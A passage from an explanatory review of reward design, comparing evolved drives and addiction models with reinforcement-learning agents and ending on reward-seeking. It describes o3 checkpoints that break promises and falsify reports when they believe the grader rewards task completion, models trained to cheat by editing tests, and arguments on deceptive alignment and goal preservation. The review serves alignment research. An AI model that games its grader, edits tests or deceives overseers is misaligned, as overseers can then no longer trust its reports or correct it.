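In Singh and colleagues' earlier paper, an agent gains fitness only by eating, but it cannot eat while thirsty, and food and water are in different corners. They tested 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best one gave −0.05 for each step when the agent was both hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry, so thirst added a penalty of 0.04. Every reward function that beat the best one mirroring fitness penalised thirst. But when the penalty was too large, agents avoided thirst and ate too seldom.

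The small penalty for thirst also treats a means as an end, but it helped the agent, whereas the small reward for a useful step in the three-state example trapped it. The difference is that the researchers tested each reward by the fitness it led to over a whole lifetime. Singh and colleagues accept the textbook advice that reward should specify what an agent should achieve, not how. They point out that their successful exceptions came from extensive search, which designers who add a bonus by hand have not done.

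### Simulations in which rewards evolve

Singh and colleagues tried rewards one after another. In other simulations, agents inherit their parents' rewards with random mutations, and a reward spreads if the agents that have it survive and reproduce.

David Ackley and Michael Littman built the first well-known simulation of this kind in 1991. Their agents lived among plants, predators and sheltering trees, and each had two small neural networks. The agent inherited the first, which rated how good its current situation was and never changed during its life. The second chose the agent's moves and learned to repeat those that raised the rating. Ackley and Littman reported that populations with both evolution and learning lasted longest, but gave no statistics.

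In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the world and ran each kind of population 4,000 times, for up to 2,000 steps each time.

| Population | Average survival in steps |
|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Fixed networks | 905 |
| Random movement | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

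Agents that combined evolution and learning did best, as Ackley and Littman had found, but they lasted only about 60 steps longer than agents that only learned. The true gap is probably somewhat larger, because the time limit cut short more of the combined runs. Evolution without learning did worse than random movement. These figures do not measure what the agents had evolved to value.

Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, measured that directly. Their agents hunted for food in a simulated flat world. Each agent's reward at every step was

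$$r = w_{\text{food}}\, n + 0.01\, w_{\text{act}}\, |a|,$$

where n is the number of food items it ate and |a| is the force of its movement. The agent inherited the two weights from its parent with small mutations, then learned a policy from scratch. Eating added energy and moving used it up. Agents with more energy were more likely to have offspring and less likely to die. The weights started near zero, and each run lasted 300 to 400 generations.

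The reward for food became positive in all five runs. The reward for movement became slightly negative in three, as expected when movement costs energy, but strongly positive in the other two. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that a positive reward for movement helps newborn agents, who have to explore before they have found any food, though it could make skilled adults waste energy. If so, this reward resembles the taste for novelty in the foraging experiment. When the researchers kept moving the food between corners, the reward for movement was mostly negative in all five runs.

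They also added poisonous items, each of which drained about half as much energy as a normal item provided. In most runs, the agents evolved a positive reward for eating poison, but they had a larger reward for normal food and survived anyway. Selection can evidently leave a mistaken drive in place if it does little harm, much as ordinary training can leave a wrong goal in place when the levels that expose it are rare. When food was so plentiful that agents lived about 19 times as long, even the reward for normal food evolved only weakly.

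Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) saw the opposite problem, a reward that omitted something essential. Their simulated agents were rewarded only for energy and lost interest in mating until the researchers rewarded mating as well.

### When somebody optimises the cue

Asphalt attracts mayflies by accident, but people design food, games and websites to attract other people. These traps can be harder to escape because their designers profit from making them more effective.

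Lehman (2023), in *Machine Love*, built a small model of this. The simulated agent has five needs and always attends to the lowest unmet one. The needs come from the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy, which runs from physical needs such as shelter up to self-actualisation. Each useful square on the agent's grid has a salience, which determines how attractive it is, and a replenishment rate, which determines how fast it satisfies a need. In the supportive version, more attractive squares also satisfy needs faster. In the adversarial version, Lehman added squares that looked very attractive to an agent in need of belonging but satisfied that need slowly. The agent preferred these squares, spent longer on them, and met fewer of its needs on average. The more slowly the squares satisfied the need for belonging, the less time the agent had for higher needs.

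Lehman then let an optimiser redesign the supportive world to maximise engagement, meaning the time the agent spent satisfying its needs. Engagement and the number of needs met rose together at first. Then the optimiser filled the grid with highly attractive squares that hardly satisfied the agent, which raised engagement further but reduced the number of needs met. When the optimiser maximised needs met instead, engagement also rose.

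The model shows that an optimiser that maximises the response to a cue can turn a good environment into a trap without anyone intending harm. It does not show how badly people would do, because the agent follows fixed rules and cannot learn that the attractive squares are worse than they look, whereas a person might eventually notice and leave.

### The argument from evolution

Some writers use the history of evolved drives to argue that advanced AI systems will have unintended goals. Their first premise is that selection for reproductive fitness produced creatures that want other things. People want food, sex and company, and many use contraception, which lets them satisfy their desire for sex while preventing the reproduction that made this desire useful to their ancestors. The second premise is that training resembles selection, because both processes repeatedly change an agent, through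 its genes or its network weights, and favour the changes that score better on some outside measure. They conclude that a trained agent may come to want something other than its reward, and that the difference may show only in new surroundings.

The first premise is well supported, and the foraging experiment helps explain why it holds. Whether the conclusion follows depends on how strongly it is stated. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength*, a post on the Alignment Forum, accepts a weak version, in which an agent's behaviour may move an unknown distance from what its training favoured, but rejects a strong version, which implies a sharp break.

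### How far the analogy holds

The second premise is more doubtful, partly because it is unclear which natural process corresponds to training. Genes build a brain that learns from inherited rewards, and an adult's goals, such as becoming a violinist, emerge from years of experience rather than being encoded in the genes. On this view, evolution corresponds to the designers, who choose a learning algorithm and a reward, and training corresponds to a single lifetime. The mismatch between hunger and fitness would then be an example of a misspecified reward, not evidence that a trained agent will fail to want the reward it gets.

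This objection changes what the analogy supports, but the comparison with a single lifetime is also imperfect. People often refuse drugs that they expect to be intensely rewarding, so adults do not simply want whatever would trigger their inherited rewards most. The original comparison between training and evolution also fits better when a system keeps learning after training, because training, like evolution, has then produced a learner.

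A second objection is that evolution has no goal that its creatures could fail to meet. According to the Alignment Forum post, fitness is a measure of how strongly selection favours a trait, not a target. Selection can even reverse, as when it favoured dark peppered moths while soot blackened English towns, then pale ones when the air cleared. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, likewise describe evolution as having no preset objective or error signal, only the minimal test of survival to reproductive age. Many training methods, by contrast, compute an error and adjust the network to reduce it.

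That difference is real, but the mismatch between fitness and reward does not depend on it. Singh and colleagues defined an explicit fitness function and searched for the reward that maximised it, and the winning reward still favoured novelty over food. But the mismatch made the agent better at the task that fitness measured, which limits the argument. A mismatch does harm only if the agent or its surroundings change so that the drive no longer increases fitness.

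Unlike evolution, trainers can also watch an agent, change its reward, or build a situation to test what it is pursuing, such as a CoinRun level with the coin moved. But they can correct an agent only in situations they think to create and can judge correctly. Selection was limited in a similar way, since it corrected the mayflies' behaviour over a vast number of generations but never in the presence of asphalt.

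Human drives still serve fitness fairly well in many settings. Hunger keeps people alive, most parents care for their children, and there are more than eight billion people, though in many countries people now have too few children to replace themselves. This is evidence against the idea that evolved drives stop serving fitness entirely once a species becomes intelligent. It is weaker evidence that such drives are safe in general, because we can't count the lineages that died out when their drives failed badly. Kanagawa and Doya's simulation suggests that selection keeps the most important drives aligned with fitness but lets less important ones drift away from it.

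So the weak version of the argument still holds. Selection by an outside measure can produce agents with other goals, and those agents can look successful until conditions change. CoinRun and similar experiments already establish this for trained agents, so the evolutionary cases are more useful as a guide to which errors are likely to last. These are errors that did little harm in the old environment and errors that compensated for a weakness the agent has since outgrown. The evolutionary cases can't be used to estimate how often training will produce such errors or how much harm they would do, because both depend on the training method and on how well its designers test the result.

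## The comparison with addiction

Mayflies lay eggs on asphalt because their surroundings have changed but their senses have not. Addictive drugs, by contrast, act directly on the brain chemistry that animals learn with. Neuroscientists model this with the same learning rule that trains many artificial agents, so some AI safety researchers have borrowed their equations. Others compare behaviour, pointing to how single-minded and deceptive people can become in pursuit of a drug.

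### A surge that learning cannot cancel

Once an agent predicts a reward correctly, the temporal-difference error δ is zero and learning stops. In Redish's 2004 model of cocaine addiction, this never happens with a drug. Suppose the agent moves from state *s* to state *s′* and gets the drug there. Its error is

$$\delta = \max\big\{\gamma\,[R(s') + V(s')] - V(s) + D(s'),\; D(s')\big\}.$$

R is the drug's ordinary reward, and D is a surge of dopamine that the drug causes no matter how well the agent predicted it. Because the formula takes the larger of the two quantities, δ never falls below D.

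In the simulations, Redish set R to 1 and D to 0.025. If we also assume a learning rate of 0.1, no discounting, and nothing of value after the drug, each dose adds at least 0.1 × 0.025 = 0.0025 to the value of the state that leads to the drug, while the value of a natural reward levels off.

| Times received | Value of a natural reward of 1 | Value of the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
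| 100 | 1.00 | 1.16 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 2.16 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 3.41 |

The two are hard to tell apart for the first 30 or so receipts. This matches Redish's account of addiction, in which people first take a drug because it is rewarding and only gradually come to take it compulsively.

In this model, the agent's value estimate keeps rising only because of the maximum in the formula. Without it, the error would be R − V + D, which reaches zero when V is 1.025. The surge would then act as a slightly larger reward, which the agent would learn to expect. With the maximum, the estimate rises while the reward stays at 1, so the fault is in the value function, not the reward.

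The agent in the model can still turn down the drug as its value grows, because it chooses between options according to their values. With these numbers, an alternative worth 3 remains more valuable than the drug until the agent has received the drug about 835 times. Redish cites studies in which people chose cocaine less often when researchers offered them more money instead. The model also implies that paying people to abstain should work best early on, before the drug's value has grown much, and that drug users should respond less to price. In Redish's simulation, consumption of natural rewards fell nearly twice as steeply with cost as consumption of the drug.

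### Tests on animals

The model also predicts two bursts of dopamine in experienced drug users. The burst for a natural reward moves to the cue that predicts it, but a drug should cause one burst at the cue and another when the user receives the drug. Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, reports that researchers have since observed both bursts, though in different parts of the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation. *Disordered gambling*, a review, describes the evidence from humans as less clear.

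A more distinctive prediction concerns an effect called blocking. Suppose an animal has learned that a light predicts food, and an experimenter then presents a tone with the light before the food. The animal learns little about the tone, because it already expects the food and δ is close to zero. With a drug instead of food, δ would still be at least D, so the tone should gain value.

In *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus*, Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007) tested this with cocaine, and the animals showed blocking anyway. In *Learning that a cocaine reward is smaller than expected*, Marks, Kearns and colleagues (2010) tested the related claim that every dose raises the drug's value. They trained rats to press two levers for equal doses, then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. The model implies that the remaining lever should have kept gaining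 value, but Redish concedes that the results did not fit.

The best support comes from research on nicotine. In *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*, Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014) trained 134 rats with either food or nicotine. Over ten daily sessions, some rats learned that a cue predicted the reward, while others got the cue and the reward at separate times. For four more sessions, a second cue accompanied the reward. The researchers then let the rats press a lever that turned on the second cue, and measured those presses as a share of all presses. A share of 50% would mean the rats had no preference for that lever.

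| Reward | First cue had predicted the reward | First cue had not |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 59% | 69% |
| Nicotine | 57% | 55% |

Food produced blocking, but nicotine did not. The nicotine result is hard to interpret because even the rats with nothing to block their learning had not clearly learned the second cue (their 55% was not reliably above 50%). The difference between the two rewards was also not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.08).

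Jaffe and colleagues then looked at the seven rats that had responded most strongly to the first nicotine cue. These rats pressed for the second cue 74% of the time, compared with 50% for the weakest responders. Strong and weak responders to food did not differ in this way. Redish takes this as evidence that the model applies to a susceptible minority, which would fit the observation that only a small proportion of animals keep taking a drug despite strong deterrents. This interpretation is plausible, but it came after the earlier tests had failed, and it relies on seven rats.

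The type of drug may matter too. Jaffe and colleagues point out that nicotine strengthens the dopamine bursts that are thought to carry δ. Cocaine instead slows the removal of dopamine and tends to reduce the neurons' firing. If this explains the different results, Redish's equation may suit nicotine better than cocaine, the drug for which Redish devised it.

### Revisions to the model

In the original paper, Redish called it "highly unlikely" that a drug's value could grow forever, and suggested multiplying every reward and every surge by 0.99ⁿ, where n is the number of times the agent has received the drug. With the numbers above, all the surges could then add at most 0.0025/(1 − 0.99) = 0.25 to the drug's value. The same factor would also weaken natural rewards, so after 100 doses a natural reward of 1 would count as only 0.37.

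Dezfouli, Piray and colleagues (2009), in *A Neurocomputational Model for Cocaine Addiction*, objected that this fix had no clear purpose in decision-making. They also pointed to the failed blocking prediction and to evidence that long-term users respond less to natural rewards, which the original model did not explain. In their revision, the agent measures its errors against a baseline:

$$\delta = \max\{r + V(s') - Q(s,a) + D,\; D\} - (\bar R + \kappa).$$

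Q(s,a) is the learned value of the action, and R̄ is a running average of past rewards. The extra term κ starts at zero, rises slowly with each dose, and falls when the agent gets natural rewards. Once R̄ + κ is as large as D, the error can reach zero, so the drug's value stops growing and the model predicts blocking. The higher baseline also makes natural rewards less rewarding by comparison. If food brings a reward of 1 and the baseline rises from 0.2 to 0.7, the food exceeds it by 0.3 instead of 0.8.

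This fits the evidence better, but it gives up the central idea of the original model, since the agent can now learn to cancel the surge.

Drugs may also distort learning by weakening the response to outcomes that are worse than expected. The US National Institute on Drug Abuse's *Featured Paper of the Month* (2019) reports that in rats that had given themselves cocaine, dopamine neurons did not reduce their firing as they normally would when an expected reward failed to arrive. *A neuronal mechanism underlying decision-making deficits during hyperdopaminergic states* reports that cocaine and amphetamine made animals slower to learn from losses but not from wins.

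Such a learner overvalues anything that gives a reward only some of the time. Suppose a lever gives a reward of 1 on half of all presses. A learner that weighs wins and losses equally settles on a value of about 0.5. A learner that learns from losses at a quarter of the rate it learns from wins settles at about 0.8, where the average upward and downward corrections balance. This overestimate is finite and doesn't require a surge.

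By 2021 Redish regarded addiction as a symptom with many possible causes, of which the dopamine surge is only one. A teenager who smokes to look cool, for example, is planning with a false belief. Two tests of how much rats value a drug also give conflicting results. Rats will press a lever more times for cocaine than for the sweetener saccharin, but most choose saccharin when researchers offer them both. Redish suggests that the two tests engage different decision systems, probably habit and planning. If so, no single value function could predict what a rat will do.

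### Wanting and liking

None of these equations measures pleasure. In the 1950s researchers found that animals and people would repeatedly stimulate certain parts of their own brains. People reported that the stimulation they sought most was not always the most pleasant.

The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson call the pull towards a reward "wanting" and the pleasure it gives "liking". They separated the two experimentally by recording rats' facial expressions. Changing the rats' dopamine signals affected how hard they worked for a reward but not their expressions of pleasure. Changing their opioid signals did affect those expressions. Redish considers the value function closer to wanting, because it guides choices.

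In their theory of addiction, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system more sensitive to drug cues. Wanting can then grow while liking falls, which would explain why some people crave a drug they no longer enjoy. Manu (2025), in *Rethinking computational models of addiction*, argues that the theory explains craving better than the earlier models but cannot explain recovery. Many people stop using drugs without treatment, and the theory describes no process that would reverse the sensitisation.

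Only wanting has a clear counterpart in ordinary reinforcement learning. An artificial agent's value function guides its choices, but its reward is just a number used in training, and nothing in the formalism represents enjoyment. The closest parallel is the CoinRun agent, whose value function favoured the end of the level over the coin. That preference came from where the coin had been in training, not from a growing sensitivity to cues.

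### A drug in the game of Snake

In *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018) tried to reproduce addiction in an artificial agent. They used the game Snake, in which a snake grows as it eats and dies if it hits a wall or itself. The snake started four cells long on an 8-by-8 grid that always held one healthy seed and one "drug". The seed gave a reward of 20 and added one cell to the snake. The drug gave k times as much reward and added u cells, which made the snake harder to steer.

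They call behaviour addictive if the agent takes the larger immediate reward although this reduces its total reward over the game. For an n-by-n grid and a starting length of L₀, they derived a condition that should guarantee such behaviour:

$$\frac{k-1}{\gamma} > n^2 - L_0.$$

They also required k/u < 1, so that the drug gives less reward per cell of growth than seeds do. They trained agents 20 times in each of three settings, with γ = 0.9.

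| Setting | k | u | (k − 1)/γ, which should exceed 60 | k/u, which should be below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect from the drug | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Weak drug | 1.5 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.38 |
| Strong drug | 6 | 8 | 5.6 | 0.75 |

Behzadan and colleagues state that the strong drug satisfies both conditions, but it fails the main one, which requires a value above 60, because (6 − 1)/0.9 is about 5.6. k would have to exceed 55 to satisfy this condition, and u would have to be larger still. A single drug would then make the snake at least 60 cells long on a board of 64 cells.

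Because the experiment did not meet the condition, it could not confirm the analysis. Addictive behaviour was still possible, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The agents with an inactive drug scored much higher than the others. Agents with an active drug ate slightly more drugs than seeds, but the difference was not significant. Behzadan and colleagues suggest that these agents may have got stuck on a mediocre strategy that more exploration could have fixed.

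Another, simpler explanation for an agent taking the strong drug is that the drug gives a higher discounted return than seeds do. Two random squares on this grid are about five moves apart on average. Suppose a snake eats one seed immediately and another every five moves forever. With γ = 0.9, its discounted return is 1/(1 − 0.9⁵), or about 2.4 times the reward for one seed. The strong drug immediately gives six times the reward for one seed. An agent trained to maximise discounted return should therefore take the drug even if it dies on the next move. It would look addicted only because Behzadan and colleagues judged it by its total undiscounted reward.

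The drug in Snake also works differently from the drug in Redish's model. Its reward is large but genuine, so it enters the error δ as R, without the extra term D that learning cannot cancel in Redish's model. The agent learns what the drug is worth, δ falls to zero on average, and the drug's learned value levels off. To test Redish's mechanism, the researchers would have had to change the learning rule so that δ stayed positive whenever the snake ate the drug.

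The experiment is closer to theories that explain addiction by impatience, in which drugs bring quick rewards and delayed consequences. Even then, it models at most why an agent might prefer a drug. *Opposite environmental gating of the experienced utility (‘liking’) and decision utility (‘wanting’)* warns against confusing models of drug reward with models of addiction, which involves losing control over drug use.

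### Four ways a goal can change

Drug use can also change what a person cares about. In *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, Herd, Read and colleagues treat this as part of a wider problem, because an artificial agent may also lose a good goal it started with. They distinguish four kinds of goal change.

| Kind of change | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation drift | The agent comes to value new things | A person learns to like mushrooms |
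| Representation drift | The agent's goal stays the same, but it understands the terms differently | A person decides that cows count as pets and should be protected like them |
| Motivation hacking | The agent deliberately edits what it values so that it is easier to satisfy | A person accepts an implant that causes permanent ecstasy |
| Representation hacking | The agent deliberately changes its picture of the world so that its goal seems achieved | An agent that values rabbits simulates them instead of looking after real ones |

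Herd and colleagues argue that preventing one of these changes tends to make another more likely. Motivation drift happens because people come to value things that predict reward, such as money. Designers could prevent it by giving an agent a fixed goal and making it work out each time which actions would achieve it. But the agent will keep learning, and its understanding of the goal may change. An agent with the fixed goal of making people happy might eventually decide that the best way is to force heroin on them.

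People have some protection against this because value spreads from their original goals to other things. A Christian who helps the poor in order to follow God's word may keep helping after losing their faith, because they have come to value helping in itself. An agent with only a fixed goal lacks this protection.

The spread of value that protects people from representation drift also makes them vulnerable to hacking. An agent that judged the implant by its current goals would refuse it, because those goals would go unmet. But people have learned from experience that new pleasures are good, so the idea of the implant appeals to them before they have tried it. Designers could make an agent predict the full consequences of every option and judge them by its current goals, but this would take far more computing power. Herd and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent uses quick learned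 values to choose what to think about and full predictions to decide how to act. Even then, the agent might settle for simulated rabbits unless its goal clearly excluded them.

These are arguments about possible designs, not experimental results, and Herd and colleagues call for more analysis of specific proposals. The trade-off is clearest between a completely fixed goal and values that can spread without limit, and it could be milder for designs in between. But Marklund and colleagues' three-state example, in which a little value attached to a useful step trapped the agent, is a reason to doubt that spreading values protect reliably. The former Christian still does good because helping the poor is worthwhile without the original reason, but many other means are not worthwhile without the goal they served.

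### Addicts and misaligned agents

Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner compare behaviour instead of learning rules. Mir-Montazeri had treated people with addictions on a psychiatric ward. Their post on the Alignment Forum describes "Dave", a composite of several patients, who repeatedly comes home in tears, persuades his family that he has changed, and disappears a few days later with their valuables. They suggest that people like Dave are a real example of an agent that pursues a single goal at everyone else's expense, which AI safety researchers had mostly discussed in theory.

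Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner are referring to instrumental convergence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek some of the same means, because these help with almost any goal. Of the five means Bostrom lists, they find three in addiction: acquiring resources, improving technology and preserving one's current goals. They do not find cognitive enhancement. They also argue that deception follows from an addict's situation, because someone who relies on people who oppose their drug use for money or shelter has a reason to appear to share those people's goals.

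Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner then look for lessons in addiction treatment. For example, they compare medication that reduces cravings to editing an AI system's internal goals, and group therapy to having several AI systems watch each other for signs of misalignment. These comparisons suggest questions to investigate, but they do not show that any of the methods would work on an AI system. For example, motivational interviewing, in which patients talk about what matters most to them, strengthens values that the patient already has. They admit that giving such values to an AI system is essentially the alignment problem.

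They acknowledge other limits too. Addiction tends to damage a person's thinking, which restricts the harm they can do, while an AI system is not restricted this way by default. Addicts are also human, so people can understand them in ways that might be misleading when applied to a machine. The comparison also does not fit deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well during training so that its developers will not change its goals, because addicts do not appear to face an immediate threat of having their goals changed.

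The claim that addicts are single-minded is weaker than the post suggests. Manu cites evidence that people with severe addictions still weigh drugs against other rewards, considering the size, delay and effort involved, and that many abstain when someone offers them an alternative. Rats also prefer the company of other rats to drugs, even after extended use. A doctor on a psychiatric ward mostly meets people whose addictions have gone badly wrong, and rarely those who recovered on their own.

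The claim about preserving goals has a more serious problem. Many people with addictions say they want to stop, and some seek treatment. An agent protecting its current goal would not ask for help removing it. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner suggest that drug culture protects the goal by making quitting harder, but they concede that individual addicts probably do not intend this.

Their argument about deception is more convincing, but it does not depend on addiction. Any agent has a reason to hide its goal when it needs help from people who would refuse if they knew that goal. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner make a similar point when they say that managing other people's beliefs is common throughout human culture.

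### Refusing a drug in advance

Byrnes uses drugs to make almost the opposite point. In an example that *Reward Function Design* reprints, a person avoids a highly addictive drug because they do not want to become addicted. The drug would strongly trigger the brain's inherited reward, but taking it is bad according to the person's learned values, and the person acts on those values.

Suppose the plan to take the drug has a learned value of −5, and staying at home has a value of 1. Taking the drug would produce a reward of 10. With a learning rate of 0.5, one dose would raise the plan's value from −5 to 2.5, above the value of staying at home. But the person stays at home, so they never take the drug and the plan's value is never corrected.

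Some people go further and change the reward itself. A person with an alcohol addiction may take disulfiram, which makes them ill if they drink, and a person with an opioid addiction may take naltrexone, which blocks the euphoric effect of opioids. Byrnes describes this as essentially editing one's own reward function to agree with one's learned values.

Byrnes uses this example to illustrate goal misgeneralization. Most people would call the behaviour good judgement, but Byrnes describes it from the position of a programmer who wrote the reward function and sees an agent refuse the outcome it was supposed to seek, then alter its reward to match its own preferences.

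The example also challenges part of Herd and colleagues' argument. They claim that a rational agent driven by reward would accept the implant, since it would bring more future reward than anything else. This holds if the agent's learned values accurately predict that reward. But an agent that learned its values from ordinary life might rate the implant badly, as many people rate heroin, and refuse it.

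People may also have a reason to restrict their own future choices that most artificial agents lack. People discount delayed rewards in a way that can reverse their preferences as the rewards get closer. Suppose a drink this evening is worth 5, a clear head tomorrow evening is worth 8, and a delay of d days divides a reward's value by 1 + d. This evening, the person prefers the drink, by 5 to 4. Five days earlier, the person would have preferred the clear head, by about 1.1 to 0.8, and so would have had a reason to take disulfiram. Standard reinforcement learning multiplies value by the same factor for each step of delay, so waiting alone never reverses the order of two rewards. Byrnes's example does not need such a reversal, because a low learned value is enough.

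### Shared mechanisms and resemblances

The comparison is strongest for the learning rule. *Dopamine prediction errors in reward learning and addiction* (2019) reviews recordings from primates, rats and mice in which the dopamine response moved from a reward to the cue that predicts it, as the temporal-difference error does in artificial agents.

Animals and artificial agents can also keep pursuing something after it has lost its value. Researchers have trained rats to press a lever for food, then made the food nauseating. Rats with little training stop pressing, while rats with extensive training tend to continue. An artificial agent that relies on stored values makes the same mistake, as in the earlier example with the light and the hatch. In both cases the choice depends on a stored estimate, and an agent that makes a new prediction of the outcome can avoid the error.

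An ordinary artificial agent does not share Redish's surge, because it has no chemistry that keeps δ positive, and a large reward does not keep it positive either. Somebody would have to build the fault into the learning rule, or the agent would have to gain access to its own learning signal.

A lasting error can arise without a drug, however. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* describes a simulated agent that represents each situation by what usually followed it under the agent's old behaviour. If that representation stays fixed while the agent's behaviour changes, the agent can no longer estimate values correctly, and a large positive error recurs each time it reaches the goal. An artificial agent that kept learning with an outdated, frozen representation might develop a similar fault. This is a more plausible cause of addiction-like learning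 in machines than a very large reward, but so far the evidence comes from a simulation designed to explain addiction in people.

The other parallels are resemblances rather than fully shared mechanisms. Both an addict and a misaligned agent may lie to people who could stop them, but the lying follows from their situation and is not evidence of how either acquired its goal. Withdrawal and drug tolerance depend on the body, and an artificial agent has no counterpart to them unless somebody builds one. Byrnes's example involves a partly shared mechanism, since learned values can also overrule reward in an artificial agent that plans ahead. But a person also refuses because of what they know about addiction and everything else they care about, and an artificial agent would have to acquire both to refuse for the same reasons.

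## Agents that pursue or corrupt the reward signal itself

An artificial agent may find ways to raise its reward signal without doing what its designers want. How likely it is to try depends partly on whether training makes it want reward itself or only the things that earned it reward in the past.

### Whether reward becomes the goal

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that training will not generally produce agents whose main aim is reward. The argument starts from how training uses reward. In the simplest policy gradient method, which adjusts a policy directly, the network's weights θ change after each action by

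$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, G\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

where G is the return that followed the action and α is the learning rate. The gradient points in the direction that makes action *a* more likely in situation *s*, and G scales the step. The policy need not receive G as an input, and nothing in the formula requires it to represent or predict reward.

Suppose a robot gets a reward when somebody presses a button, which they do each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The network has been processing rubbish and bins when the reward arrives, so the update strengthens that processing. Later the robot learns that the button causes the reward. If it already cares about putting rubbish in bins, it won't press the button itself, because the resulting updates would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves the rubbish where it is. A person might refuse a drug they expect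 to enjoy for much the same reason.

Turner argues that although training selects for policies that get more reward, it selects for wanting reward only as strongly as for wanting anything else that always accompanies reward, such as reaching the end of the level in CoinRun. Certain algorithms have been proven to converge on the policy with the highest reward, but the proofs assume that the agent tries every action, and a robot that never presses its own reward button doesn't learn to press it.

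Critics reply that the tie breaks once an agent understands how it is being trained. Suppose each of 100 training tasks is worth 1 point, and on 2 of them the grader rewards a wrong answer instead of the right one. An agent that always tries to do the task earns 98 points. One that works out what the grader will reward earns 100, so training tends to favour it. Both would earn 100 with a perfect grader, so the argument applies only if the reward contains errors. The agent must also be able to predict those errors and sometimes act on the prediction, since training cannot strengthen behaviour that never occurs.

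Language models plausibly meet these conditions. Their pretraining data includes a great deal of text about reinforcement learning, so they can already produce thoughts about graders when reinforcement learning begins, and it can strengthen those thoughts from the start. Turner conceded in 2025 that the original argument had missed this, and now regards the matter as an empirical question.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

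In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Apollo Research and OpenAI, July 2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tried to answer that question for language models. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards, where a grader is any process that scores the model in training, testing or use. The boat that circled the lagoon does not count as reward-seeking, because it had no notion of a grader.

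A reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically when the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, the researchers gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs. They fine-tuned one copy on about 9,200 invented documents, such as memos, style guides and news articles. Half described a grader that prefers, for example, double quotation marks in code, and half described company leaders who prefer single ones. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies then wrote code. If each copy follows the grader's supposed preference, the grader influences the model more than the leaders do.

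The documents described what people and graders prefer but not how AI models respond, so the models had no behaviour to copy. Stating the preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model might not believe it or might realise it was being tested. The opposing preference was needed because models in early trials that learned one party's preference tended to assume the others shared it.

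Let p₁ be how often a model shows some behaviour when it believes the grader favours it, and p₂ how often it does so when it believes the grader favours the opposite. The study's main measure is the gap in log-odds,

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2},$$

which avoids understating changes near 0% or 100%.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leaders. The method usually identified whom a version had learned to please, except that the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on average in three of four sets of tasks. The original model already favoured the grader, and this version had learned its new aim least well of the three, so the training may have failed rather than the measurement.

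They then tested four checkpoints, or saved stages, from the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3, a run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding-style features, six pairs of authorities and two directions of preference. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. In pairs without the grader, the gap between the two authorities changed comparatively little. The shift toward the grader was clear on short Python problems but uncertain on some longer ones.

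Coding style is harmless, so the researchers repeated the test using honesty instead. The model had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain editing tool, but could complete its task only by using it. In one condition, the documents said the grader rewards completing tasks while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. In the other, the documents said the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
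|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

A second task, in which the model could falsify a report, gave the same pattern.

The study also covered two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding problems until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one style feature, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned this kind of cheating, so the training seems to have taught the models something broader than how to edit tests, at least in coding.

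These results count against a strong reading of Turner's argument, in which reinforcement learning would leave a model indifferent to its grader, but they do not show that any model wants reward for its own sake. As Højmark and colleagues point out, a model that pleases its grader to protect some other goal would give the same results. The trend also comes from a single training run of a model that is now well behind the leading ones, and most of the tasks were short. Højmark and colleagues also cite an Anthropic finding on a newer model, Claude Fable 5. When researchers steered the model against its internal representation of a grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. Because this finding comes from a different method and another company's model, it makes it less likely that the o3 result is a quirk of the invented documents.

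### When the reported reward is wrong

Even an agent that doesn't try to manipulate its grader has to learn from the rewards it receives, some of which may be wrong. An earlier paper by Everitt and others, *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), models this formally. Each state *s* has a true reward R*(s) and an observed reward R̂(s), both between 0 and 1. The state is corrupt if the two differ, whatever the cause. In one example, a household robot observes a high reward in the shower, where it does nothing useful.

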